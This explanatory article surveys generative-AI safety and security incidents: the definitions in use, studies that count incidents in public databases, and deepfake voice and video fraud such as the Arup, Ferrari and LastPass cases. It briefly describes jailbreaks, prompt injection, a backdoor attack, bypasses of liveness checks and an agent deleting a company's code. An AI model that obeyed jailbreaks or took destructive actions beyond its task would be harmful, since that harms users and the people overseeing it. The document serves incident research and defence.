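# Security and safety incidents involving generative AI

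## Safety, security and what counts as an AI incident

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Most people use it for ordinary tasks such as writing letters, programs or advertisements, but some use it to steal money, humiliate acquaintances or break into networks. It also causes harm that nobody intended. Researchers, regulators and journalists sort these harms into two older categories, safety and security, but disagree about the boundary between them.

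A large language model (LLM) is the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how vendors train a model to refuse by collecting a large set of prohibited requests and adjusting the model until it becomes less likely to comply with them. This training and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs are its safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to ignore them.

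A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying what they did not. Voice cloning is the audio form, in which a program uses a recording of someone speaking to generate new sentences in the same voice. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan used a commercial product from ElevenLabs to clone celebrities' voices and generate hateful and violent speech in them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) takes this case from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue of reported harms.

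An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. An agent's wrong command takes effect at once, whereas a person usually has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before it has consequences.

### Dividing by intent or by what needs protection

Engineers have long used "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attacks, though not very consistently. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps among them. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). Qi and colleagues point out that this made careful definitions a precondition for talks on nuclear risks.

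Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether it still matches. An attacker, Eve, can corrupt the message too, but unlike noise she can adapt to the defence by attaching a new checksum that matches the altered message. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

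Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by what needs protecting. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, while security work tries to stop malicious outsiders from harming or exploiting the system. Their second dimension is intent. Security specialists nearly always assume an adversary, while safety specialists mostly have not, although they have done so more in recent years.

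An attacker who knows of a fault can trigger it every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million uses. Safety engineers therefore try to minimise the average loss over the situations likely to arise, while security engineers try to minimise the largest loss that an opponent could inflict. A safeguard can meet one of these goals but not the other. If a chatbot refuses nearly all the harmful requests that ordinary users make, its refusal training has reduced accidental harm, but a single reliable jailbreak still defeats it as a security measure. Qi and colleagues apply this distinction to a dispute over jailbreaks that extract bomb-making instructions. Critics say the instructions are too naive to be dangerous, and they may well be right about the safety hazard, but the guardrail has still failed.

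Security specialists judge such breaks against a short list of goals:

- Confidentiality means that people without permission cannot read protected information. For an AI system this includes its training data and its users' conversations.
- Integrity means that nobody without permission can alter the system or its data, or make it malfunction. A jailbreak violates the integrity of a model's guardrails.
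- Availability means that the system works when legitimate users need it. An attacker can threaten it with a flood of dummy requests.
- Authorisation means that only people with the right to order an action can bring it about.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the standard security properties. *SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024), a survey of 240 recorded incidents, adds authorisation, accountability and non-repudiation (people cannot later deny what they did). The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also adds accountability.

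Safety and security often fail one after the other. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car breaches the car's security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. An event like this, which puts both at risk, is an overlap incident.

### One fraud under several definitions

A hypothetical case shows how far the definitions diverge. A criminal uses an ordinary subscription to a commercial voice-cloning tool to clone a manager's voice from a recorded conference talk, then phones the manager's firm and asks for an urgent transfer. Someone in the accounts department recognises the voice and sends the money. The tool did what it is sold to do, and the criminal did not hack it or bypass any safeguard.

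Judged by intent, the voice fraud is a security event, because someone caused the harm deliberately. Lin and colleagues list the intentional misuse of chatbots to produce disinformation or malicious code as a security concern, and voice fraud is similar misuse. But their formal definition of security covers attacks on an AI system's own data, algorithms or operations, and the criminal attacked none of these. Read literally, the definitions make the fraud neither a safety nor a security incident, because the harm was intended and the AI system was not attacked. This looks more like a gap in the wording than a deliberate exclusion.

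Classified by what was being protected, the fraud is a safety matter for the toolmaker, because the harm fell on someone outside the AI tool and the tool's own confidentiality, integrity and availability were intact. For the firm, it was a security failure of authorisation, because money left its account on the order of someone with no right to give one. The classification therefore depends on whether the boundary is drawn around the AI system or around the business that lost the money. If the tool had required proof that the speaker consented, and the criminal had forged that proof, the AI system's own security would have failed as well. For this reason, Qi and colleagues treat malicious use in general as a problem for both disciplines. Safety training teaches a model to refuse, and security work has to keep determined abusers from getting round those refusals.

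In *When it comes to AI incidents*, McGregor and Grosse (2025) treat security as the part of safety that deals with malicious people. Within security, they separate attacks on AI ("AI security") from attacks that use AI ("offensive AI"). The invented fraud is offensive AI, but if the cloned voice had fooled a bank's automatic voice check, the same criminal with the same tool would have attacked an AI system. Their examples of AI security incidents include a similar case in China, in which criminals allegedly used face-swapping to get past a facial recognition system. This scheme seems the most useful of the three for sorting real cases because it shows whose defences failed.

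Government usage follows none of them closely. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the UK government supported, included under safety the prevention of AI "being used for nefarious purposes" (quoted by Lin and colleagues). On 14 February the same government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Voice fraud thus went from a safety problem to a security problem within a few weeks, in documents with the same sponsor. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" here refers to crime and threats to the state, largely regardless of whether anyone attacked the AI.

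The choice between "safety" and "security" can have practical effects. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical device safety, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues fear a similar omission in AI, where academics may use "safety" to include security while policymakers take it to mean only protection against accidents.

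### Misuse, misbehaviour and incidents

May and colleagues classify each incident by its origin. Misuse is harm caused by a person using an AI system for a harmful or improper purpose, as with the cloned voice. Misbehaviour is harm caused by the system doing something its makers or users did not intend, such as an agent wiping a folder it should have left alone.

Other authors define misuse differently. Hoffmann limits the word to use against the developer's intentions, so an app built to make fake nude images of real people counts as "harm by design", with both the developer and the user at fault. This distinction matters for remedies, since one can ban such an app but would hardly ban every image generator, but it is hard to apply from outside. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell in 48 whether someone had misused a general tool or built one for the purpose. Lin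 and colleagues define "misuse" more broadly, to include a patient's reliance on a chatbot's false medical advice, which most people would call an accident.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or a breach. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Its definitions, set out in *Name it to tame it*, use "hazard" for an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused harm, and legal definitions differ from both the OECD's and the database's.

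Older industries offer a precedent for counting near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose reportable incidents include some malfunctions that hurt nobody. One objection is that a count combining deaths with narrow escapes is hard to read as a measure of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unsettled both the boundary between an incident and a near miss and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The second question is pressing for generative AI because one model may serve millions of people and fail many of them in the same way.

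A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could exploit, even if no one ever does. A demonstration is a test in which researchers exploit a vulnerability to show that the attack works. Hoffmann finds that most of the attacks on AI systems in the AI Incident Database took place in experimental settings and led to no real-world harm. Security researchers found flaws in GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, that would let an attacker change its responses or leak a developer's data. Others showed that they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into the oncoming lane. The distinction between a demonstration and real-world harm is occasionally unclear. In one experiment, researchers found an attack that could make ChatGPT release training data containing phone numbers and home addresses, which presumably belonged to real people.

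Realised harm is harm that a real party has suffered, and only incidents provide evidence of it. Demonstrations are still informative, though more about attacks than about accidents. A contrived failure in a laboratory reveals little about how often the same failure will occur in ordinary use. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and a single successful test proves that such a method exists, though not that anyone will find it worth using.

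### Sorting incidents by adversary and by design

Much of the dispute over labels is easier to handle if one asks whether an adversary took part in the incident and whether the AI system worked as designed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions real cases for two of the four possible combinations of answers, a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. Hoffmann describes cases that fit the other two.

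| | AI system worked as designed | AI system did not work as designed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary** | Criminals use generative AI in a $25.6 million scam. | Users jailbreak ChatGPT and obtain instructions for crimes. |
| **No adversary** | Starbucks adopts scheduling software, and its staff lose predictable hours and income. | An AI system deletes a company's code by accident. |

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, belongs in the upper right cell with the jailbreak.

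The Starbucks case is the least familiar kind. The software worked as the company wanted, matching shifts to forecasts of how busy each store would be, but employees got constantly changing schedules, often at short notice. Hoffmann calls this integration harm, meaning damage that a working system does because of the setting in which people use it. It is neither misuse nor misbehaviour as May and colleagues define them, so those two categories do not cover every kind of harm. Hoffmann's examples all come from older kinds of AI, such as product search and gunshot detection. Generative AI probably causes integration harm too, for example when students learn less because a chatbot writes their essays, but such harm can seldom be tied to a dated event, and incident databases mostly miss it.

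*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) argues that security must come first because attackers can undo any safety measure built on an insecure system. That is true where there are attackers, but the lower row includes cases without them, such as the baristas' case, where better security would not have helped.

It is not always clear whether someone intended harm or whether a system worked as designed. Some people feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016, as a case in this grey area. Hoffmann regards intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle. A voice-cloning tool that accepts any recording without checking whose voice it is works as designed, but a firm defrauded with a cloned voice could reasonably argue that the design itself is faulty.

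## What surveys of reported incidents have counted

Several research teams have sorted hundreds of incidents along these lines to find out which kinds are common. Nearly all of them start from a few public databases, whose entries come mostly from the press.

### How a news report becomes a database entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Its editors review each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident number. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also has people check its entries. It includes public controversies, so a dispute over a planned system can get an entry before anyone has come to harm.

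The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is largely automatic. Software collects news coverage, then generates a summary and a reason for treating the story as an incident or a hazard. One entry, *AI-Driven Insurance Claim Denials Lead to Harm and Lawsuits in the US* (2026), covers insurers' use of AI to reject medical and property claims, which has reportedly led to wrongful denials and deaths. Several companies have done this over a long period, so a database that admits only single events would have to split the entry up or leave it out.

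Totals therefore depend heavily on the choice of database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, took 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The monitor's automatic collection and broader definition probably explain most of this gap, though some of it may reflect how the study credited cases that appear in more than one source.

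Press reports also give incomplete information about who did what. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, uses the articles to identify who supplied and who used each AI system, because the databases' own fields for these roles follow other definitions. It codes a party as unknown when an article gives only a category such as "scammers". In a fraud with a cloned voice, both the criminal and the toolmaker may well be coded as unknown.

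### Safety and security incidents up to 2023

May and colleagues carried out what they believe was the first survey of how the AI incidents in these databases relate to safety and security. They found that the two often overlap, and that deepfakes make up most of the overlap involving generative AI.

On 2 January 2024, May downloaded four databases with 2,397 entries in total: 1,294 from AIAAIC, 632 from the AI Incident Database, 423 from Where in the World is AI?, which lists cases by location, and 48 from the AI Vulnerability Database, which covers security weaknesses. An entry qualified if it described an actual event from 2014 to 2023 in which safety or security was at risk, and if its source reports were still online. That left 648 entries, or 442 without duplicates, and a closer reading reduced them to 240. The survey draws mostly on AIAAIC, which supplied 183 of the 240, perhaps because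 the other databases largely repeat its entries.

| What the incident put at risk | All | Misbehaviour | Misuse | Serious consequences | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 132 | 123 | 9 | 91 | 12 |
| Security only | 62 | 31 | 31 | 37 | 29 |
| Both | 46 | 25 | 21 | 32 | 15 |

The automotive sector accounts for 76 of the 132 safety incidents, and Tesla's driver assistance for 50. These accidents involved no attacker, and they are much of the reason that misbehaviour was the cause of 123 of the 132.

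A system's own misbehaviour, rather than misuse, caused 56 of the 108 incidents that put security at risk. That includes half of the incidents that put only security at risk and 25 of the 46 that also put safety at risk. Apple's Face ID, for example, failed to tell nearly identical people apart. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a facial recognition system misidentified people, and infected people came into contact with healthy ones as a result.

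Most misuse incidents (52 of 61) put security at risk, but a security incident was about as likely to come from a malfunction as from misuse. At least in this sample, "safety" and "security" therefore cannot be used as substitutes for "misbehaviour" and "misuse".

Generative AI accounts for 56 of the 240 incidents. In the security-only group, 20 of the 29 generative AI cases involved language models. People misused the model in 13 of those 20, such as by writing phishing emails or hijacking a Twitter chatbot through prompt injection, and 10 of the 13 had serious consequences. In the overlap group, 12 of the 15 generative AI cases were deepfakes. All 12 were criminal misuse, typically fraud or getting past an identity check, and 9 had serious consequences.

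Nine out of 12 is 75%, but a figure from so few cases is very loose. Suppose that the 12 were a random sample of all such deepfake incidents, and let *p* be the true share with serious consequences. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for small samples, contains every value of *p* that satisfies

|0.75 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/12)

The square root is the typical sampling error in a sample of 12, so the formula keeps every true share that could fairly easily have produced 9 out of 12. The data are therefore compatible with anywhere from roughly 47% to 91% of these incidents turning out badly.

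Even this range is too narrow, because the 12 were not a random sample. Failed deepfake frauds seldom make the news, so the true share with serious consequences is more likely to be below 75% than above it. For a safety incident, "serious" means a serious accident, but for a security incident it means only that someone exploited the weakness, so a completed deepfake fraud would presumably qualify however small the loss.

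In 25 of the 62 security-only incidents, someone found a weakness but nobody maliciously exploited it. These cases are closer to vulnerabilities than to incidents, and they fit poorly with the rule that something must have happened. Some of the exploited cases also look more like researchers' demonstrations than crimes, including a backdoor attack on AI models in mobile apps, taken from the vulnerability database. May coded all 240 cases, so the labels are one person's judgement, with no second set to compare them with.

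In 2023, the survey's last year, security-only incidents outnumbered safety-only ones for the first time, by 26 to 19. About 17 of the 26 security-only incidents involved generative AI, although ChatGPT had been public for only 13 months by the end of that year. The survey is a useful record of the period before AI agents came into wide use, but its proportions probably do not describe 2026.

### What goes wrong with generative AI

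Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and picked out by hand the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out incidents involving cars, robots and facial recognition. They did not use the OECD monitor, because no person reviews its entries and its definition of an incident is broader.

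Two of the researchers trained on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and met from time to time to settle their disagreements. For each incident they recorded the kind of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. The categories therefore overlap. These were the most common failures, together with two that bear directly on security:

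| Failure | Incidents out of 499 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 56 |
| Failure to meet users' expectations, such as gibberish | 36 |
| Weakness to adversarial prompting | 19 |
| Failed safeguards | 13 |

Malicious use appears in 40% of the 499 incidents. Adversarial prompting, which includes jailbreaks and prompt injection, appears in 4%, and failed safeguards in 3%. At most 32 incidents involved either. This suggests that most recorded misuse resembles the hypothetical voice-cloning fraud, in which nobody had to bypass any safeguards.

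That inference needs some caution because a news story about a deepfake usually describes the victim and the fake, and may not mention whether its maker had to get round a filter. The coders could therefore have missed some failed safeguards. On the other hand, where reports of sexual deepfakes named the tool, it ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. People who run such a model on their own computers can remove its filters, so they don't need a jailbreak.

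Some incidents combine a system fault with a user's mistake. When lawyers presented false AI-generated information in court, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination and improper use, because the lawyers had not checked the output. Both failures were necessary for the damage. The coding scheme sensibly allows such a case to count as both human and technical, since choosing between the two seems unhelpful.

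Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. The study's largest category, autonomy harms, appears 178 times and consists mainly of impersonation, identity theft and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. In all but one case, these harms fell on people or organisations other than the user. Hallucination was the failure that most often harmed users.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that pre-release tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect its users, while the people in the deepfakes depend on controls over how others use it. They also argue that accountability breaks down when the people who benefit from a technology bear few of its risks. They acknowledge that slow harms to users, such as overreliance or isolation, could change the balance over time, but databases rarely record these harms.

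The survey counts 499 incidents, but some of the harms it records may never have happened. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the advice as wrong although the report did not establish whether it was.

The study also cannot show which failures caused which harms, because press reports seldom contain enough detail. An earlier preprint by Li and colleagues has the same counts, but its abstract describes most incidents as "caused by" problems of use. The version in the proceedings of the AIES conference uses "associated with" instead, which is the better wording.

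Some of the most serious kinds of incident are nearly absent. The coders recorded loss of life five times, self-harm once and cyberattacks 11 times. Only three incidents involved AI-generated code, too few for their own category. Specialised catalogues, including a ledger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the Agent Incident Registry, now cover some of these kinds of incident.

### Why a survey of all AI found the opposite

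Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions in 2024. They used language models to classify 639 incident reports, covering AI of every kind, by the type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, most of the harms were not malicious, and the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. Autonomy harms were the most frequent in both studies.

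Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the technology. May's table makes that plausible, because so many of its incidents with older kinds of AI were vehicle accidents, which are unintentional and often hurt the driver. Generative AI can produce a likeness of someone who has never used the system, so it more often harms people who weren't using it. Hutiri and colleagues, who studied harms from speech generators, also found that most fell on people other than the user.

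Still, the two surveys differ in coding method as well as subject. One used language models and the other used human coders with a worst-case rule, and either choice could shift cases from one category to another. A cleaner test would apply one coding scheme to both kinds of AI.

May's data come close to allowing such a test. Misuse accounts for at least 25 of the 56 generative AI cases (the 12 deepfakes and 13 of the language model incidents), or 45%, which is close to the 40% that Li and colleagues found. Across May's whole sample, misuse accounts for only 61 of 240 cases, or 25%. The agreement between the two studies on generative AI is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both draw on AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database and must share many cases.

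### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Recorded incidents have continued to rise. The Stanford AI Index, an annual report that takes its totals from the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). The total rose by about 55% each year. These figures cover all AI, not just generative AI.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label every entry in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. About half of the incidents are labelled "intentional". The largest category of risk is malicious actors, and the vast majority of incidents in that category are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the AI systems involved.

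The shares of fraud and of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reports. The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same years, but the number of such incidents may have risen because the total grew. For example, if they had made up 40% of the 149 incidents in 2023 and 20% of the 362 in 2025, their number would have risen from about 60 to about 72.

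The tracker's developers report that the model's labels match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' labels match each other. That makes the labels reasonable for broad trends, but the developers warn that some are wrong and that anyone relying on a pattern should check it by other means.

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 insurance study by Romanosky and Robinson for RAND, a US research organisation, has the most lopsided result of these surveys. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, it examined 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, of which 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. The 713 incidents are more than the whole database held for AI of all kinds when May downloaded it.

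Differences as large as the one between this 84% and the 40% of Li and colleagues come from labelling and selection at least as much as from events, so the gap does not show a jump in misuse. RAND's category groups incidents by content and includes false, deceptive or manipulative material as well as fake media of real people, so a chatbot's false statement could count even if nobody meant harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) covers all kinds of AI and categorizes incidents differently. Its category "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" accounts for only 8.5% of incidents.

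Romanosky and Robinson also examined 249 lawsuits over generative AI. In 150 of them (60%), the claim concerned intellectual property or how a developer had trained its model. Hinton concludes that documented harm and litigation are occurring in different areas. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, adds that businesses that deploy AI hardly appear in the data yet.

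A likely reason for the mismatch is that a lawsuit needs a defendant whom the claimant can identify and who can pay. A publisher that objects to a model's training knows which company to sue, while the victim of a cloned voice usually does not know who made the call. *Visible to the Court* finds a similar mismatch between incidents and the opinions of US federal courts. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of incidents but have no clear counterpart among the court opinions, and discrimination is about three times as common among incidents as among opinions on similar topics.

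Insurance claims are no better as a measure. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, yet it does not make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz, an insurer, says this is partly because many AI losses are filed as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in them. Employees may also use public AI tools without approval, which leaves little trace. Insurers have some commercial interest in people believing there is a large hidden risk, but the filing problem still makes low claims figures weak evidence of low losses.

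### Why the counts are not rates

A database includes only incidents that somebody noticed, published and submitted. Li and colleagues expect it to hold too many sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few problems that companies find while developing and testing their own products, because companies have little reason to publish them. People who use AI at work or university without permission also have good reason to keep quiet when it goes wrong.

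Editors' interests may add to the effect, because editors who look for a type of incident will find more of it. In a roundup of incidents from April and May, the AI Incident Database (2025) gave prominence to scams with familiar voices and to deepfake disinformation, which its editors had been tracking around the world. The reports that editors find may also lack detail. May and colleagues could not establish the specific harm in 38 of their 62 security-only incidents, and suspect that sources often leave it out for legal reasons.

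This bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In the survey by Li and colleagues, malicious use outnumbers hallucination by 198 to 56, or about 3.5 to 1. If a case of malicious use is more than 3.5 times as likely to reach the databases as a harmful hallucination, hallucinations do harm more often. This is plausible because a fake video of a politician is meant to be seen, while an office worker who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may never learn it was wrong, and may not tell anyone if they do.

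Trends over time suffer from the same problem. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the database

Between 2023 and 2025, the total recorded in the database rose about 2.4-fold. If use grew tenfold and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by about three quarters. But if, with the same growth in use, journalists lost interest in routine cases and the share reported dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, harm per use rose by about 20%. The database contains only the recorded total, which is consistent with either possibility.

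*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares the numbers of incidents and lawsuits with what businesses spend each year on access to the leading AI models. Since 2023 that spending has grown 25-fold and the number of lawsuits about threefold, so lawsuits per dollar have fallen to 12% of their 2023 level. Incidents per dollar have also fallen.

Business spending is a better denominator than none, and using it makes the rise in raw totals look less alarming. But it is a poor match for the incidents, most of which involve deepfakes. Their makers tend to use consumer apps or free models that do not appear in the spending figures. A dollar also buys much more AI output than it did in 2023, and lawsuits may be filed years after the harm.

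The counts also ignore severity, so a failed scam call and an app with thousands of victims may each count as one entry. The databases record voice fraud comparatively well, but calculating even its rate would require knowing how many voices people clone in a year, which toolmakers generally do not publish, and how many of the resulting calls are attempts at theft, which only the criminals know.

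## Cloned voices and faces in fraud

Impersonation fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager, relative or official to ask for money or access, is much older than generative AI. It used to be risky if the victim knew the real person, because the voice or face would be wrong. Cloning removes much of that risk, often using recordings that the impersonated person has published.

### How a program imitates a voice or a face

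*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the two usual steps of voice cloning. An encoder turns a recording into a compact numerical description of the speaker's voice, and a decoder then generates speech that fits this description. The decoder can start from typed text or from another person's speech. If it starts from speech, it keeps the words and replaces the voice, so a criminal can talk on the phone in someone else's voice.

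A short recording can be enough to clone a voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) gave a commercial service from ElevenLabs recordings of each speaker's responses to two prompts, and the service produced a cloned voice that could read any text. It cost as little as $5 a month.

Many programs that fake faces take a person's appearance from pictures of the target and the facial movements from another person's video, or work out the movements from a soundtrack, and then draw new frames that combine the two. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, describe a program that can do this from a single image, and others that run in real time. A real-time swap lets a fraudster answer questions on a video call while looking like someone else. A recorded fake is easier to polish but can't respond to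 anything unexpected.

### From choosing a target to taking the money

The criminal first needs a victim who can pay or grant access, and someone the victim trusts whose voice or face is available to copy. Company executives are suitable people to impersonate because they give interviews and talks. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, also describes "distress" scams, in which criminals clone a relative's voice and pretend the relative is in trouble.

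Fraudsters often make first contact by text message or email, and language models help them write these messages. According to the FBI, the models can quickly write official-sounding emails in the style of a chief executive. Investment fraudsters use them to run thousands of conversations that each look different. Fraudsters may use a cloned voice or face only later, when the victim needs convincing.

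The fraudster then pressures the victim, usually by claiming that the matter is urgent or secret. Urgency leaves the victim little time to think, and secrecy discourages the victim from asking a colleague, who might quickly expose the fraud. Finally, the victim makes a bank transfer or cryptocurrency payment, or gives away a password.

### The Arup fraud and two attempts that failed

On 29 January 2024, Hong Kong police received a report that fraudsters had taken HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from Arup, a multinational engineering and design firm based in London with more than 18,000 employees.

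An employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. Insurance Business' *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with US$25 million* recounts that the employee feared it was phishing. The employee set the suspicion aside after a video call with people who appeared to be the finance chief and several other colleagues. Dezeen reported that the fake finance chief asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee made them and discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters.

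Police described the case in early February without naming the company. Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, said that everyone on the call except the victim was an imitation. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) also quoted Chan as saying that the criminals had found video and audio on YouTube of the people they imitated. Police had not made any arrests yet. According to the South China Morning Post, they had not seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme in the city before.

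Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. It said the fraud had not affected its financial stability or operations, and none of its internal systems had been compromised. An employee with access to the company's money made the payments, so the criminals did not need to break into those systems.

A similar attempt on Ferrari failed that July. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that an executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a confidentiality agreement and asked for discretion. The messages did not come from Vigna's usual business number, and in the phone call that followed, the impersonator said the matter was too confidential for his normal phone. He added that the deal might run into difficulties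 related to China and needed a currency hedge.

The imitation was convincing and even had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. He asked the caller which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

An attempt on LastPass, a password manager company, failed. In the company's own account, *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee*, Kosak (2024) says an employee received calls, texts and at least one voicemail imitating the chief executive's voice. They came through WhatsApp, which was not a normal channel for company business, and pressed the employee to act quickly. The employee ignored them and told the security team.

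The employee at Arup and the executive at Ferrari were both suspicious. The Arup employee was reassured by a video call on which criminals had faked all the other participants. The Ferrari executive asked for information that was not in public recordings of Vigna. Three cases are too few to establish how often such checks work, particularly since companies may be more willing to publicise the attempts they foiled, but the contrast suggests that having a way to check a suspicion is more important than noticing something odd.

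A personal question doesn't help if the criminal knows the answer, and one who had been reading Vigna's messages might have known the book. Phoning the supposed caller back is a stronger check, provided that the number comes from the company's own records. A criminal with a cloned voice can't answer the real executive's phone without also taking over the line, for example by tricking the phone company into moving the number to another device (a SIM swap). SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, warns that even a callback to a "known" number is no longer reliable, which seems too pessimistic. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, against 24,768 about business email compromise, its category for frauds like the one on Arup.

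### Fake applicants and identity checks

Some impostors apply for jobs. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lip movements don't quite match the speech, or a cough can be heard but not seen. These applicants usually appear to want access to the employer's computer network. If the company hires them, it gives them a password and perhaps a laptop, so intrusion defences have little to detect. SecureWorld links the method to North Korean IT workers who have taken remote jobs at US companies to steal data and earn money for weapons programmes.

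The imitation can also be less exact than in the Arup fraud, because an employer who has never met the applicant does not know how they should sound, and the face only has to match the identity documents.

Automatic identity checks face the same problem. When a customer opens an account online, the software may run a liveness check, which asks them to make a movement in front of the camera to show that a live person is present. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested such challenges against real-time face swaps, which the researchers fed in through a virtual camera (software that the computer treats as a webcam). They matched each borrowed face to the volunteer's gender and ethnic group, because mismatches in these are the most likely to spoil the swap. The test used only six volunteers and two swapping tools, far too few to estimate how often criminals succeed. But the alleged face-swapping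 scheme in China that McGregor and Grosse mention suggests that the threat is real.

Automated voice checks may accept some cloned voices that a human listener would reject. These programs compare two recordings and calculate how similar the speakers are. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested eleven publicly available speech models against the judgements of 1,290 listeners. When a clone and a real recording had the same high similarity score, listeners were less likely to accept the clone as the same speaker. Tang and Groh infer that a bank's voice check would probably have this weakness, but they did not test any bank's system, which might have other defences.

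### What the official loss figures include

The FBI's figures for 2025 only loosely separate AI-related fraud from the rest. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). People aged 60 or over lost $352 million of the $893 million.

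| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million |

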